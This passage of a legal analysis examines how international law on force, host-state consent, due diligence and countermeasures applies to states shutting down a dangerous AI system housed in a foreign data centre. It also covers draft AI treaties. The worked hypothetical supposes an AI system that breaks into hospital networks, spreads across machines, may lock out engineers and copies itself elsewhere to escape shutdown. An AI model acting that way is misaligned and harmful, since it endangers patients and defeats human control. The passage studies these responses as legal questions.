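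If a dangerous AI system has copies in several data centres, the acting state might need several operations to disable it. The Tallinn experts would assess related incidents from the same originator together when deciding whether they amount to an armed attack. France, Singapore and NATO agree in substance. Ten power cuts in one host state over a week could therefore amount to an armed attack even if none of them would alone.

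### Where states and experts divide

Governments disagree most about operations that cause loss of function without physical damage. France and the Netherlands accept that an operation with no physical effects may be a use of force in some circumstances, according to CCDCOE's *Use of force*. Singapore goes further and says that a sustained, long-term outage of its critical infrastructure could be an armed attack. Italy calls the classification of operations that merely cause loss of functionality "controversial", although Schmitt and Pakkam quote its government as listing disruption of critical infrastructure among the consequences that might qualify as an armed attack. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, takes the wider view because states now depend so heavily on networks that disabling them can do as much harm as physical destruction. This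 argument is persuasive for a national power grid, but less so for a single commercial data centre whose customers can move elsewhere.

How long an outage lasts may matter as much as what stops working. France doubts that a loss of function can be an armed attack if its effects are limited or reversible. Schmitt and Pakkam cite a suggestion by the scholars Terry Gill and Kinga Tibori-Szabó that a cyber operation that does no immediate physical harm could be an armed attack if it keeps a state from performing essential functions for a prolonged period and is not easily reversed. An overnight outage at a tax office would not meet that test.

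On *purely economic harm*, states rejected a proposal to treat economic coercion as force when they drafted the UN Charter in 1945, and again in UN talks about 25 years later. Yet the Netherlands and Denmark no longer rule out that a cyber operation with very serious economic effects is force, and Norway says that sabotaging a state's banking system may be. Only France has said unambiguously that economic damage alone can amount to an armed attack. Buchan considers all these positions too broad, arguing that the ban on force is a ban on violence and that other rules can deal with economic injury. Even under the French test, the lost business of 40,000 customers would fall far short of an armed attack, unless those customers' failure paralysed whole parts of the economy.

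*Deleting data* is harder to classify. Buchan thinks it can cross the threshold. *Elements of Use of Force*, a chapter by Erin Pobjie, suggests otherwise, because an act that damages something other than a person or an object probably falls outside the ban. States also disagree about whether data are an "object" under the law of armed conflict, and UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, sorts their interpretations into restrictive and expansive ones. That law governs how parties fight a war that has already begun, so it offers only an analogy here.

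None of these positions addresses model weights specifically. Corn and Jensen think corrupting an AI developer's training data is unlikely to be force, and the same reasoning should apply to deleting the weights of the system in the worked case. If the operation also erased another customer's only copy of an expensive model, the loss could be enormous but would still be mainly economic, unless people or machinery depended on that model.

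Scholars also disagree about whether Article 2(4) sets a minimum level of gravity. Tom Ruys argues that it covers even small uses of force, since the drafters wanted an all-inclusive prohibition. Buchan replies that this would trivialise a rule whose breach has very serious consequences. The answer might decide whether burning out a single rack of servers counts as a use of force.

### Damage nobody wanted

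The acting state in the worked case wants to stop a program and may hope that nothing breaks. According to Buchan, most writers on the use of force think a state's intentions matter. Most of those who have examined the point closely require *hostile intent*, meaning an intention to use force against the particular state that suffers it. On that view, a spying operation that accidentally disables a foreign network is not a use of force. Buchan argues instead for *objective responsibility*, under which a state is responsible for the forcible effects it causes, whatever it intended.

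Both sides of the debate over whether a use of force requires intent cite the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, which the United States blamed on outdated maps. Supporters of the requirement point out that China did not specifically accuse the United States of breaching the ban on force. Buchan answers that China spoke of an attack that broke international law "whether deliberate or not", and that Russia and Iraq said it violated the Charter. He also notes that none of the recent national positions he surveyed makes intent a condition, and that Australia and New Zealand expressly count effects that were "intended or reasonably expected".

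This evidence is suggestive but does not settle the law. Buchan concedes that none of the three governments specifically cited the ban on force, and a national position may omit intent only because its drafters never considered it. His practical argument is stronger. A victim can seldom prove what a foreign government intended, and requiring intent would leave the victim of a malfunctioning military AI system without the protection of Article 2(4).

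The two views probably lead to the same result for the power cut. Writers who require hostile intent can infer it when forcible effects are virtually certain, and a state that cuts the cooling to halls full of working servers can expect some of them to overheat. The dispute matters more if a targeted stop goes wrong, for example if a shutdown command corrupts the machines' built-in software and leaves them useless. If a use of force requires intent, this accident does not qualify. Buchan's answer would depend on whether a reasonable state would have expected the damage. He would treat almost any damage as foreseeable if the acting state had used an AI tool without testing it enough to predict its behaviour.

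Deaths also raise the problem of *causation*. Suppose one of the 40,000 customers is a hospital, and patients die because the power cut makes its records unavailable. Buchan analyses this in two steps. *Factual causation* exists if the patients would have lived but for the operation. *Legal causation* also requires a link close enough for the state to answer for the deaths, and governments test this differently. Norway looks for directness, which might exclude deaths from delayed treatment several steps after the outage. The United States considers whether the harm "proximately" results from the operation, a standard Buchan finds vague. Australia, New Zealand and the African Union consider what effects were to be expected, the test Buchan prefers.

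The deaths would probably count under the test of expected effects, because a state that blacks out a large commercial data centre should expect that some of the centre's customers provide medical care. Precautions alone would not rule them out, since Buchan's test depends on what a reasonable state would have foreseen, not on how careful the state was. The answer might differ if the hospital had a well-tested backup that failed for a very unlikely reason.

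The factual "but for" test has a weakness that could matter if an AI system threatened several countries at once. If three states independently cut the power to a data centre at the same moment, each could argue that the centre would have lost power anyway. Buchan accepts that none of them would then be responsible under the test. Some scholars propose a different test for such cases, but he sees little sign that international courts have adopted it.

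### Classifying the three acts

The *targeted stop* is very probably not a use of force, and almost certainly not an armed attack. It breaks nothing, and the data centre can soon use the machines again. Entering the system first does not change this. Buchan concludes from state practice that placing software in another state's network, even software capable of attack, is not a use of force, though it may be an unlawful threat of force. The classification would be less certain only if the operation spread to other customers or destroyed equipment.

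The *power cut* is probably a use of force because it ruins hardware. Confidence is moderate because the damage might fall below a minimum level of gravity and governments have said so little about Stuxnet. A short outage that ruined no hardware would probably not be a use of force, though some states might disagree if it hit essential services. The power cut as described is probably not an armed attack, but it could be one if patients died or government services failed for weeks. The acting state may not know enough about the data centre's customers to rule this out beforehand. On the American view, the power cut would trigger the right of self-defence if it counted as an unlawful use of force.

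Under settled law, the *strike* is a use of force. It is also very likely an armed attack, particularly if a missile or bomb destroys the building or kills staff. In a 2003 case between Iran and the United States over attacks on oil platforms, the International Court of Justice did not rule out that mining a single warship might be enough to count as an armed attack. The acting state would have a better argument that it had not committed an armed attack if its agents blew up one generator at night and hurt nobody, but it would still have to persuade others that an explosion inside another country was no graver than a frontier incident.

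## Can the host state agree to a shutdown, or authorise one in advance?

Consent is the simplest of the four grounds, because an act does not wrong the host state if that state has validly agreed to it. Consent can cover even the strike. But an AI system that is breaking into hospital computers may do most of its damage before anyone in the host government answers a request, so consent may come too late unless the host can give it before an emergency.

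### What valid consent requires

Under Article 20 of the Articles on State Responsibility, a state that validly consents to a particular act by another state cannot treat the act as a wrong, as long as the act stays within the limits of the consent.

Consent must come from someone entitled to give it, and who is entitled depends on the act. The head of a country's cyber security agency could probably let a foreign government stop the AI system's rented machines. For a power cut that takes the national tax office offline, the acting state would be wise to get agreement from a minister or the head of government. Relying on a provincial governor's consent would be risky in either case. When Belgium sent troops to the Congo in 1960, governments argued over whether a regional authority could consent to that.

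Coercion, fraud, corruption or error can invalidate consent. If the acting state threatens a strike unless the host accepts the power cut, the host's agreement is invalid. Error is a more likely problem with AI. If the host was told that the system occupied a dozen machines when it had spread to half the building, the host could later argue that it agreed to a different operation.

The host must consent before the operation or while it is under way. If it approves only afterwards, it gives up its right to complain, but the acting state has had to act without knowing whether approval would come. The acting state must also keep to what the host allowed, so permission to stop the rented machines does not extend to cutting power to the data halls. Breaking a minor condition has milder consequences. A visiting army that fails to pay the agreed rent for its base owes the money but does not become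 an occupying force. By analogy, reporting late on a shutdown would not make the shutdown itself unlawful.

A host state can normally withdraw its consent. In 2005 the International Court of Justice held that the Congo's consent to Ugandan troops on its territory had not been open-ended, and that the Congo could withdraw it without any particular formality. The acting state would therefore need to be able to stop a disabling operation partway through. This is feasible for the targeted stop, but if a power cut has already caused the hardware to overheat, withdrawing consent does little for the host.

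The host can waive only its own rights. If a neighbouring government keeps records in the same halls, its complaint survives the host's consent.

### The provider's agreement and the host's silence

The company that runs the data centre cannot consent on the state's behalf, because it has no power to waive the state's sovereignty over its territory. It can waive only its own claims, such as those under its contracts. Some treaties give private consent a larger role. Article 32 of the 2001 Budapest Convention on cybercrime lets investigators from one member state access data stored in another if a person with lawful authority to disclose the data agrees. But that article covers only access to data, not shutting down machines.

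The company is still worth asking, because it can stop the machines itself. If its engineers disconnect a customer at a foreign government's request, the company is exercising its own rights on its own premises, and no foreign state has acted there. If they work on the foreign state's instructions, as a contractor would, their conduct may count as that state's own. The difference between a request and an instruction may be slight when the government is also one of the company's largest customers.

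Under the general rule, silence is not consent. The host state must actually express its agreement, and the acting state may not presume it on the ground that the host would have agreed if asked. A host agency that has not opened an emailed request has therefore not consented to it. But a state can consent through its conduct. In 1910 Vinayak Savarkar, an Indian revolutionary in British custody, escaped from a ship at Marseille. A French gendarme caught him and helped the British take him back on board, and an arbitral tribunal found that France had implicitly consented through the gendarme's conduct. A host agency that sends the acting state login details for the AI system's machines has probably consented in a similar way.

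### Ships: permission after two or four hours

States can agree beforehand that silence will count as permission, and some have done so for ships. On the high seas, a ship is normally subject only to the state whose flag it flies. According to the U.S. Department of State, the United States negotiated agreements with several flag states to board their ships and search for weapons of mass destruction, modelled on earlier agreements against drug smuggling.

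Under the U.S. Department of State's *Proliferation Security Initiative Ship Boarding Agreement with Marshall Islands* (2004), a state that wants to board a ship gives the flag state the ship's name, its position and the basis for suspicion. The flag state must acknowledge the request immediately and answer within four hours of doing so. It may conduct the search itself, authorise the other state to search, join in or refuse. If it does not answer in time, the other state may board, inspect documents, question people and search the ship.

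Belize was more cautious. The Bureau of Nonproliferation's *Proliferation Security Initiative Ship Boarding Agreement with Belize* (2005) gives the flag state only two hours to reply, but allows it to ask for more time. If it does not reply, the other state must contact it to find out why. The other state may board only if it cannot make contact, and at first only to check that the ship has the flag state's nationality. If the papers confirm this, the boarding party may then question people and search.

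The main multilateral text, by contrast, is a protocol adopted through the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency. The *2005 Protocol To The Convention For The Suppression Of Unlawful Acts* forbids boarding without the flag state's "express authorization". A flag state may give standing permission to board and search its ships, or permission that applies only if it fails to respond within four hours of acknowledging a request to confirm a ship's nationality. It can withdraw either permission "at any time".

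These texts would be of limited help to the acting state. The flag state's silence allows it to search a ship, but not to detain or sink it, whereas both remote acts in the worked case go straight to disabling something. The time limits also start only when the flag state acknowledges the request, which a host government in chaos, or one that prefers not to respond, might never do. All three texts concern ships outside territorial waters. The Belize agreement leaves each government free to authorise operations on its territory, but its rule on silence does not apply there.

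Even express permission may allow less than the acting state assumes. *Protocol of 2005 to the Convention for the Suppression of Unlawful Acts*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, Verdragenbank, records Denmark's declaration that authorising a boarding under the protocol means only that Denmark will not plead infringement of its sovereignty. Denmark added that its authorities could not empower another state to take legal action on its behalf. A host that agreed to a shutdown on these terms would give up its own complaint but would not give the acting state police powers over the data centre or its customers.

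*Shiprider* agreements, under which one country's officials travel on another's vessels, offer a closer model for operations on a host's territory. According to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, more than 60 countries have some form of maritime law-enforcement agreement with the United States. It says that partners keep control of enforcement decisions in their own waters, while the United States provides technical and operational help. allAfrica's *Liberia's Blue Economy Receives Boost With Shiprider Agreement* reports that Liberia's new agreement lets officials of both countries board each other's vessels for joint operations. For a data centre, the equivalent would be a host official in the acting state's operations room with the power to approve or refuse the operation.

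### Invited teams on foreign networks

Governments already invite foreign cyber teams onto their networks. Since 2018, US Cyber Command has run what it calls *hunt forward* operations, sending teams to partner countries to look for intruders on networks that the host has opened to them. One team worked alongside Ukrainian personnel in the winter of 2021–22. The agreements behind these deployments are generally not public, so outsiders cannot compare their time limits or conditions with those of the boarding agreements. The deployments show that states will consent to intrusive work on sensitive systems when they choose the networks and their own staff are present, but not that a state would let a foreign government shut down a commercial data centre from abroad, let alone agree to this before knowing which one.

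### Oil spills and the African Union

States that join the *International Convention Relating to Intervention on the High Seas* accept in advance that a coastal state may act against their ships without asking the flag state's permission at the time. States concluded the convention in 1969, after Britain had bombed the wrecked tanker Torrey Canyon. It has been in force since 1975, according to the IMO's summary.

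The danger to the coast must be "grave and imminent" and follow a maritime casualty, and major harm must be reasonably likely. The coastal state has to consult the flag state and notify owners and others whose interests its measures would affect. In "extreme urgency" it may skip both steps, but it must report its measures without delay. The convention sets no deadline in hours. Measures must be proportionate to the damage, given how probable the harm is, how likely the measures are to work and how much damage they would cause. They must end once they have achieved their purpose. A state that goes further than reasonably necessary must pay for the damage caused by the excess, and either side can take a dispute to conciliation and then arbitration.

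Much of this would transfer to the worked case, but the data centre is on the host's own territory, whereas the high seas belong to no state. The convention also exempts warships and other state ships on non-commercial government service. A similar exemption would protect the tax office's servers, so the power cut would breach it unless the operators could keep those servers running separately.

Article 4(h) of the African Union's Constitutive Act, adopted in 2000, gives the Union the right to intervene in a member state in "grave circumstances", namely war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity. The Assembly of heads of state must decide, by consensus or, failing that, a two-thirds majority. The article sets no notice period and does not require the target government's agreement at the time. A member can leave the Union on one year's notice.

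The Union came close to using this power in December 2015, when its Peace and Security Council approved a force of 5,000 for Burundi and threatened to seek intervention under Article 4(h) if the government refused to accept it. Burundi refused, and in January 2016 the Union's heads of state declined to send the force. The article would not help the acting state in the worked case, because an AI system's attacks on hospital networks are not among the three crimes it covers, and because it empowers only the Union and not a neighbour acting alone.

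### Does advance consent survive a later refusal?

Lawyers disagree about whether an advance agreement still authorises a shutdown if the host state later objects. For example, the host might sign an agreement allowing the power cut, and a new government might then forbid it ten minutes beforehand.

Some would hold the host to its advance consent even if it later objects. States exercise their sovereignty when they bind themselves by treaty, and a promise that lapses as soon as it becomes inconvenient gives the other side no security. A government may also want to bind its successors, because the emergency it fears may include a coup. Notice periods exist partly for this reason. Belize, for example, can end its boarding agreement only on a year's written notice, although it can refuse any individual boarding.

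Others argue that consent to force must exist when the force is used. On this view, the ban on force protects a state's present will, which earlier consent cannot replace. If the ban is peremptory, a treaty that allows force over the victim's objection would be void under the law of treaties. Article 103 of the UN Charter also gives Charter obligations priority over those in other treaties. Defenders of advance consent reply that the ban never covered consensual operations, but this assumes the earlier consent is still valid, which is the point in dispute.

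State practice has not settled the matter. The Congo's permission to Uganda was largely informal and had no notice period, so the 2005 judgment is of little help in interpreting a treaty that has one. The 1960 Treaty of Guarantee for Cyprus reserved to Britain, Greece and Turkey a right "to take action" to restore the island's constitutional order. Turkey relied on this right when it landed troops in 1974, but Cyprus denied that the words covered force.

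The safer reading is that a clear refusal by the host overrides its earlier agreement to the strike, and to the power cut if that counts as force. The host might owe damages for breaking the agreement, but the acting state could not rely on that agreement to use force. The targeted stop is very probably not force, so ordinary treaty law should govern it and the host would have to respect the agreement's notice period. No court has tested either conclusion.

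### What draft AI treaties propose

Few people have drafted treaty texts for dangerous AI. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, drawing on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe, wrote the draft that deals most directly with action across borders, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). This draft proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit AI training and monitor AI chips.

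Article XII of the draft authorises members to take "Protective Actions" if there is credible evidence that any state or other actor, inside or outside the agreement, is developing or deploying superintelligence in breach of the agreement's limits, or is about to. These actions include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military attacks on AI hardware. They must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in emergencies, members must first try sanctions or appeal to the Security Council. The acting state must publicly explain its purpose and targets and say when it will stop, and the agreement's Executive Council reviews each action afterwards. Members promise not to retaliate against a compliant action or treat it as aggression or a justification for force.

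That promise works as advance consent, although the draft bases the power itself on self-defence. It goes much further than the ship agreements, since the acting state need not ask the host first or respect its refusal. Members must open suspected sites to inspectors within 24 hours of the Council's request. A member has 36 hours to acknowledge a concern raised by another member and five days to explain. Scher and colleagues hope these deadlines are short enough that members will wait before acting, but a state could invoke the emergency exception instead.

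The draft has serious legal gaps. A treaty cannot take away the rights of countries that have not joined it, so a state acting against them would need a legal basis in general international law. The draft refers to self-defence under Article 51 of the Charter, but the treaty's members cannot widen that right against non-members by agreement. The Council would initially consist of the United States and China, the two states best able to carry out such actions, so each would help judge its own conduct. Article XII requires members to minimise harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements" and has no rule on compensation. The draft would probably not cover the worked case, because it applies to superintelligence, not to an ordinary AI system breaking into hospitals.

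An earlier version, If Anyone Builds It's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, says the clause is explicit because its drafters think deterrence is central to the treaty and works better if everyone knows the consequences. The drafters also say they are "not well-versed in international law". MIRI's *Summary* (2026) still promoted the agreement in May, but Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) conceded in the version published that July that the political will for it did not yet exist. MAIM, a proposal for deterrence through mutual sabotage, involves no such agreement.

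### Terms for a data-centre agreement

Two neighbouring states could make a much narrower agreement. No government has published one for data centres. The terms below adapt the ship and oil-spill texts to the two remote acts.

| Term | Targeted stop | Power cut |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Continuing break-ins at listed essential services, traced to identified machines | The same, and a targeted stop has failed or cannot work |
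| Notice | Request to an office staffed day and night; two hours to answer; silence counts as consent | Request to a named minister; express consent every time |
| Scope | Only the machines the AI system rents | Named halls, for a fixed maximum time, after warning customers that provide critical services |
| Reversal | Preserve the disks; return control once the system has stopped | Restore power on the host's demand |
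| Compensation | Damage to anyone else's machines; all losses if the suspicion was unfounded | Ruined hardware and bystanders' losses, even if the operation was justified |

The trigger should depend on what the victim can observe. Within two hours, nobody may be able to show whether a person is directing the system, but a hospital can show which addresses the break-ins are coming from. The two hours should run from proven delivery of the request, not from its acknowledgement, or a host could block the operation by not responding. If the host refuses, the acting state should have to stop and look for another legal ground.

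The host's silence should not count as consent to the power cut, because the cut affects 40,000 customers and some of the damage is permanent. Express consent would also limit the damage, because the data centre's engineers could then move critical customers and shut down the servers before the cooling, which should save most of the hardware. A destructive remote cut would then make sense only if the AI system had locked the engineers out or would use the delay to copy itself elsewhere.

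The compensation rules in existing treaties are too narrow. The 1969 convention requires payment only for measures that exceed what was reasonably necessary. The IMO protocol also covers boardings based on unfounded suspicion, provided the ship did nothing to justify them. Under either rule, an online shop using the same data centre as the AI system could lose a week's trade to a justified power cut and recover nothing. The acting state should pay such customers first and later settle with the host state, by arbitration if necessary, whether the host should bear part of the cost.

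## What must the host state do about a dangerous AI system on its territory?

A host state that refuses the acting state's request has withheld its consent, but it has not necessarily broken the law. This matters because countermeasures are lawful only against a state that is itself in breach. The host may be in breach either because the AI system's break-ins count as its own conduct or because it failed to stop break-ins coming from its territory.

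The International Court of Justice kept these two issues apart in its 1980 judgment on the seizure of the US embassy in Tehran. Militants stormed the embassy in November 1979, and the Court did not find that they were acting for Iran at that point. Iran was still responsible because its authorities had done nothing to protect the embassy or end the occupation. About two weeks later, Ayatollah Khomeini endorsed the occupation and declared that it would continue until the United States handed over the former Shah. The Court held that from then on the occupation was Iran's own act.

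### Whose conduct are the break-ins?

The break-ins in the worked case are not the host state's conduct, but slightly different facts could change that.

If a company runs the system, the state is normally not responsible for the company's conduct, even if it owns shares in the company. But under Article 5 of the Articles on State Responsibility, the state is responsible if domestic law empowers the company to exercise governmental authority and the company is acting in that capacity. A company with a statutory mandate to defend government networks might qualify, but one testing a new model would not.

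AI complicates Article 8, the rule on instructions and control, because a system may do more than anyone asked. A ministry might hire a company to map weaknesses in foreign networks without entering them, and the company's AI system might enter them anyway. According to the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), much depends on whether the unauthorised conduct was incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it. The Commission adds that a state giving lawful instructions does not generally bear the risk that others will carry them out unlawfully. The ministry would therefore have a good defence if it had only commissioned the survey, but not if its officers had controlled the operation throughout.

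If criminals run the system, the effective-control test from the Nicaragua case applies, and sheltering or even funding them is not enough to make the host state responsible for their conduct. The host could still become responsible afterwards under Article 11 if it "acknowledges and adopts" the conduct, which means more than approving of it. A spokesman who gloats about the chaos in the acting state's hospitals is only expressing approval. A government that announces that the system will keep running until the acting state lifts its sanctions is adopting the conduct, roughly as Khomeini did in the Tehran hostage crisis.

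Article 11 may also be the only attribution rule that fits a system nobody runs, because it refers only to conduct and not, like Article 8, to a person or group of persons. No court has applied Article 11 to a machine.

### Does autonomy break attribution?

Some scholars argue that an AI system could become so independent that its acts could no longer be attributed even to the state that deployed it. In Verfassungsblog's *Who Let the Bots Out* (2024), Rohit Gupta traces the difficulty to the Articles, which always assume that organs, entities and groups consist of human beings. According to Gupta, Bérénice Boutin attributes a military system's conduct to the state through the commander who decided to use it, but not when a fully autonomous system exceeds its mandate. Paola Gaeta would attribute the conduct to the state even then, because a state actor put the system into use. *Military artificial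 intelligence and the principle of distinction* (2022) suggests treating fully autonomous weapons as state agents, akin to organs. Gupta regards this as a proposal for new law.

Gaeta's view is the most convincing for systems that a state runs, because on the opposite view a state could reduce its responsibility by deploying machines it was less able to control. Nuno Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity, argued in March 2026 that a state which deploys AI for cyber operations assumes responsibility for the reasonably foreseeable consequences. That is sensible, although foreseeability matters more to whether the state has broken a particular rule than to whose conduct it was.

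The debate matters little for the worked case because it concerns states that deployed an AI system. Where no state did, there is no link between a state and the system for autonomy to break. For systems that go rogue, Gupta himself relies instead on the duty of states to prevent harm from their territory.

### From minefields to servers

*The Corfu Channel Case* (1949), about the mines that crippled two British destroyers, is the usual authority for that duty. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania knew about them and gave no warning. The court based this partly on every state's obligation "not to allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts that violate other states' rights.

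Britain had no direct proof of what Albania knew. The International Court of Justice said that the presence of mines in Albanian waters did not by itself make Albania responsible or shift the burden of proof. But a victim cannot easily collect evidence in territory that another state exclusively controls, so the Court allowed Britain to rely more freely on inference and circumstantial evidence. Albania had watched the strait closely, and experts reported that its coastal lookouts would have noticed anyone laying mines. The Court also noted that the lookouts reported the approaching ships almost two hours before the first explosion, which left Albania enough time to warn them.

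The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* applies the principle to computers. Under Rule 6, a state must exercise due diligence to prevent its territory from being used for cyber operations that affect other states' rights and have serious adverse consequences for them. Rule 7 requires the state to take all measures feasible in the circumstances to end such operations. The experts agreed unanimously that this is binding law.

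Kenny (2023), a research fellow at the British Institute of International and Comparative Law, disagrees. He argues that diligence is a standard attached to particular rules, and that it can't be extended to another field of law without evidence that states accept it there. He ties Albania's duty to the right of ships to pass through the strait. He also points out that the Court, in the Bosnian genocide case, declined to set a general standard for all duties of prevention.

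In July 2025 the International Court of Justice gave the UN General Assembly an advisory opinion on climate change. It held that states have a customary duty to prevent significant harm to the environment, including the climate, and traced that duty back through Corfu Channel. States must act with due diligence, which requires them to do what they reasonably can but not to guarantee success. The Court called the standard for the climate "stringent" and said it rises with the probability and seriousness of the harm.

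The opinion weakens Kenny's narrow reading of Corfu Channel, since the Court used a sentence from a case about mines to support a duty about greenhouse gases. It doesn't refute his main argument, because the Court applied the duty only within environmental law, where decades of treaties and judgments support it, and did not consider cyber operations. Advisory opinions are also not binding, although states treat them as authoritative.

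The opinion's reasoning about private conduct carries over to AI more easily. Some governments had argued that they could not be held responsible for emissions by private companies. The International Court of Justice replied that private conduct need not be attributed to the state when the complaint is that the state itself failed to regulate. By the same reasoning, an acting state that relies on the host's duty of due diligence would not have to prove who, if anyone, was behind the AI system.

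### A binding duty or a voluntary norm?

Governments are divided, but most that have taken a clear position accept the duty. In statements collected in CCDCOE's *Due diligence*, the African Union, Austria, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Estonia, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland regard the duty as binding in cyberspace. Their main reason is that victims often cannot show who carried out an operation. Estonia argues that without the duty, victims would be defenceless against operations from other countries' territory.

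The United Kingdom, the United States and Israel do not accept that the duty is binding, and New Zealand is "not yet convinced". The United Kingdom cites reports in which UN experts listed it among voluntary norms, and infers that state practice does not yet support a customary rule. This inference is not conclusive, because governments often settle for a voluntary norm when they cannot agree on the law. Canada joined the consensus on the voluntary norm, but says that it does not rule out a binding duty and is still studying the question.

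Israel objects that a government can supervise a polluting power plant, whereas cyberspace is mostly private and decentralised. This is a fair point about malware spreading between home computers, but it is weaker for a commercial data centre. A data centre has an address, an owner and an electricity contract, and a government can inspect it much as it inspects a power plant.

The United States says it has not found the state practice needed for a general obligation, but adds that a state notified of harmful activity from its territory "must take reasonable steps" to address it. It does not say whether this "must" is a legal one. If an American government ignored the acting state's request, that state could still cite the American statement against it.

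Other obligations may apply even if no special cyber duty exists. Coco and de Souza Dias, in *‘Cyber Due Diligence’*, describe a patchwork of protective duties rather than treating the question as all-or-nothing. Human rights law is one possible source of such duties. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a state must address threats to life abroad that arise from AI development on its territory, based on an Inter-American Court of Human Rights opinion about cross-border environmental damage. If the break-ins endanger patients, this argument has some force, but many states deny that they owe human rights duties to people in other countries.

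### What sets the duty off

States that accept the duty disagree most about what the host must know. Most count what it should have known as well as what it actually knew. Norway thinks a state is more likely to meet this test if the attacker used well-known malware than if it used something new and sophisticated. New Zealand says that if a binding duty existed, only actual knowledge should count. The African Union, following *Corfu Channel*, does not presume knowledge merely because a state controls its territory. Under Norway's approach, a novel AI system hidden among 40,000 customers is close to the hardest case for showing that the host should have known.

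The *harm* must be serious. Denmark excludes inconvenience and minor disruption. The Czech Republic includes non-physical harm and gives attacks on medical facilities as an example, so the break-ins in the worked case should qualify. The Medicare intrusion probably would not, because it appears to have done little harm.

The operation must also affect another state's *right*. In describing this requirement, France and the African Union refer to "internationally wrongful acts", which only a state or another subject of international law can commit. Read literally, the duty would not cover an AI system without a state behind it. They probably did not mean this, because both also mention non-state actors. The Dutch wording avoids the problem by covering any activity that uses networks on a state's territory. A host that shares Britain's view of sovereignty could also object that break-ins which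 coerce nobody affect no right of the acting state.

Finally, the host must take *feasible measures*. For example, the Netherlands says that after an attack through servers in another country, it may ask that country to shut them down, which matches the request in the worked case. The host can choose other means if they work, such as blocking the machines' outgoing traffic. Austria says a state must at least inform the victim, while Italy recommends sharing information but denies any general obligation to do so.

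*Capacity* limits what is feasible. In its climate opinion, the International Court of Justice accepted that a state might not be in breach for failing to take preventive measures if it lacks the resources to understand and act on scientific information, but warned that limited means do not excuse undue delay. Estonia lists accepting help among the steps a state might take. A host that claims it lacks capacity but rejects an offer of engineers would therefore have a weak case, though no national position requires it to let a foreign agency into its networks.

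### Must the host look for trouble?

According to CCDCOE, the host state has a duty to respond but not to prevent. Norway and the Czech Republic reject a duty to monitor all online activity, and Austria adds that the duty does not justify infringing human rights. To detect every dangerous AI system, a government would have to inspect what every customer of every data centre was doing, which would itself be a serious intrusion.

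Some states accept a limited duty to take preventive measures. Ireland expects a state to take reasonable measures once it knows of an identifiable risk. Costa Rica mentions cybercrime laws and an emergency response team, and Austria requires a minimum of government infrastructure and capacity. The climate opinion goes considerably further, requiring states to have laws, enforcement and monitoring in place, to assess risks, and not to use scientific uncertainty as a reason to wait.

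If courts extended that standard to AI, a host state might have to make data centres identify their customers and report suspicious use before anything went wrong. After the events of 2026, a government with a large AI industry could hardly claim that the risk was unforeseeable. But this would be new law, and for now the acting state could not safely base its case on the host's failure to regulate.

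### The worked case before and after the request

The host is very probably not in breach before the acting state makes its request. The company that runs the data centre may have noticed odd traffic, but what it knows does not count as the government's knowledge, and the tax office sees only its own servers. The host might be in breach if its cyber agency had received alerts and ignored them.

The Australian incident shows how long this stage can last. The United States could hardly have been expected to know of the intrusion before OpenAI discovered it in August. As far as the public record shows, no government knew for another month. Unless the law required OpenAI to report the intrusion, it would be difficult to say that the United States should have known.

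Australia's own handling of the news is a useful test of when a state that has been notified of a problem counts as knowing about it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from documents that the government tabled in parliament. OpenAI's email reached Services Australia's public mailbox at 2.42 a.m. on Thursday 10 September. Staff first saw it on Friday afternoon, almost 36 hours later, during a daily mailbox check. They began to verify the claim on Monday and confirmed the weakness on Tuesday. The prime minister's office learned of it nine days after the email arrived.

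Australia was the victim here, but suppose a host state had received a request in the same way. The host could not plausibly claim that it knew only once the prime minister was briefed. A state acts through its organs at every level, and in Corfu Channel the reports of coastal lookouts counted. The latest defensible date for the host's actual knowledge of the report is Friday afternoon. It arguably should have known by Thursday morning, since a government that invites reports to a mailbox should expect urgent ones. Tuesday's confirmation is relevant to judging how quickly the host acted, because a host may check an allegation before it shuts down a customer's machines.

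The acting state can avoid most of this argument by telephoning the host's cyber agency and sending it the machines' addresses, the times of the break-ins and matching hospital logs. The host should be able to check this evidence against the data centre's records within hours. With hospitals under attack, a delay of days would be hard to defend, but a few hours of silence would not yet prove that the host had breached its duty, particularly if engineers were already at work.

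If the host then refuses even to investigate, it breaches the duty, according to the states that accept that duty. Austria's position paper gives almost the same example, with a criminal group in place of the AI system. The host does not breach the duty if it wants to help but lacks the means, or if it makes a competent attempt and the system survives. Because the breach is the host's inaction, the acting state can demand that the host make a proper effort, whatever the chances of success.

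A host such as Britain could deny that any duty exists. It might add that, even if a customary rule has since formed, it is not bound because it objected consistently. International law recognises this exception, but proving it is difficult. An acting state that has itself called the duty voluntary would struggle to argue that it is binding.

The most awkward case is a host state that investigates promptly and concludes in good faith, but mistakenly, that the acting state has identified the wrong machines. If that conclusion was reasonable on the evidence available, the host has met its obligation, even though the break-ins continue.

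## When may a state answer with countermeasures, alone or with others?

If a host state knows about the break-ins and could act against them but refuses, it has broken its duty of due diligence, at least according to the many states that regard the duty as binding. The acting state may then take a *countermeasure*, which means breaking one of its own obligations towards the host in order to make the host comply. Most countermeasures do not involve computers. In the 1970s France would not let the American airline Pan Am switch to smaller aircraft in London on flights from the US west coast to Paris. The United States responded by ordering Air France to suspend its flights to Los Angeles, and in 1978 an arbitral tribunal accepted this response.

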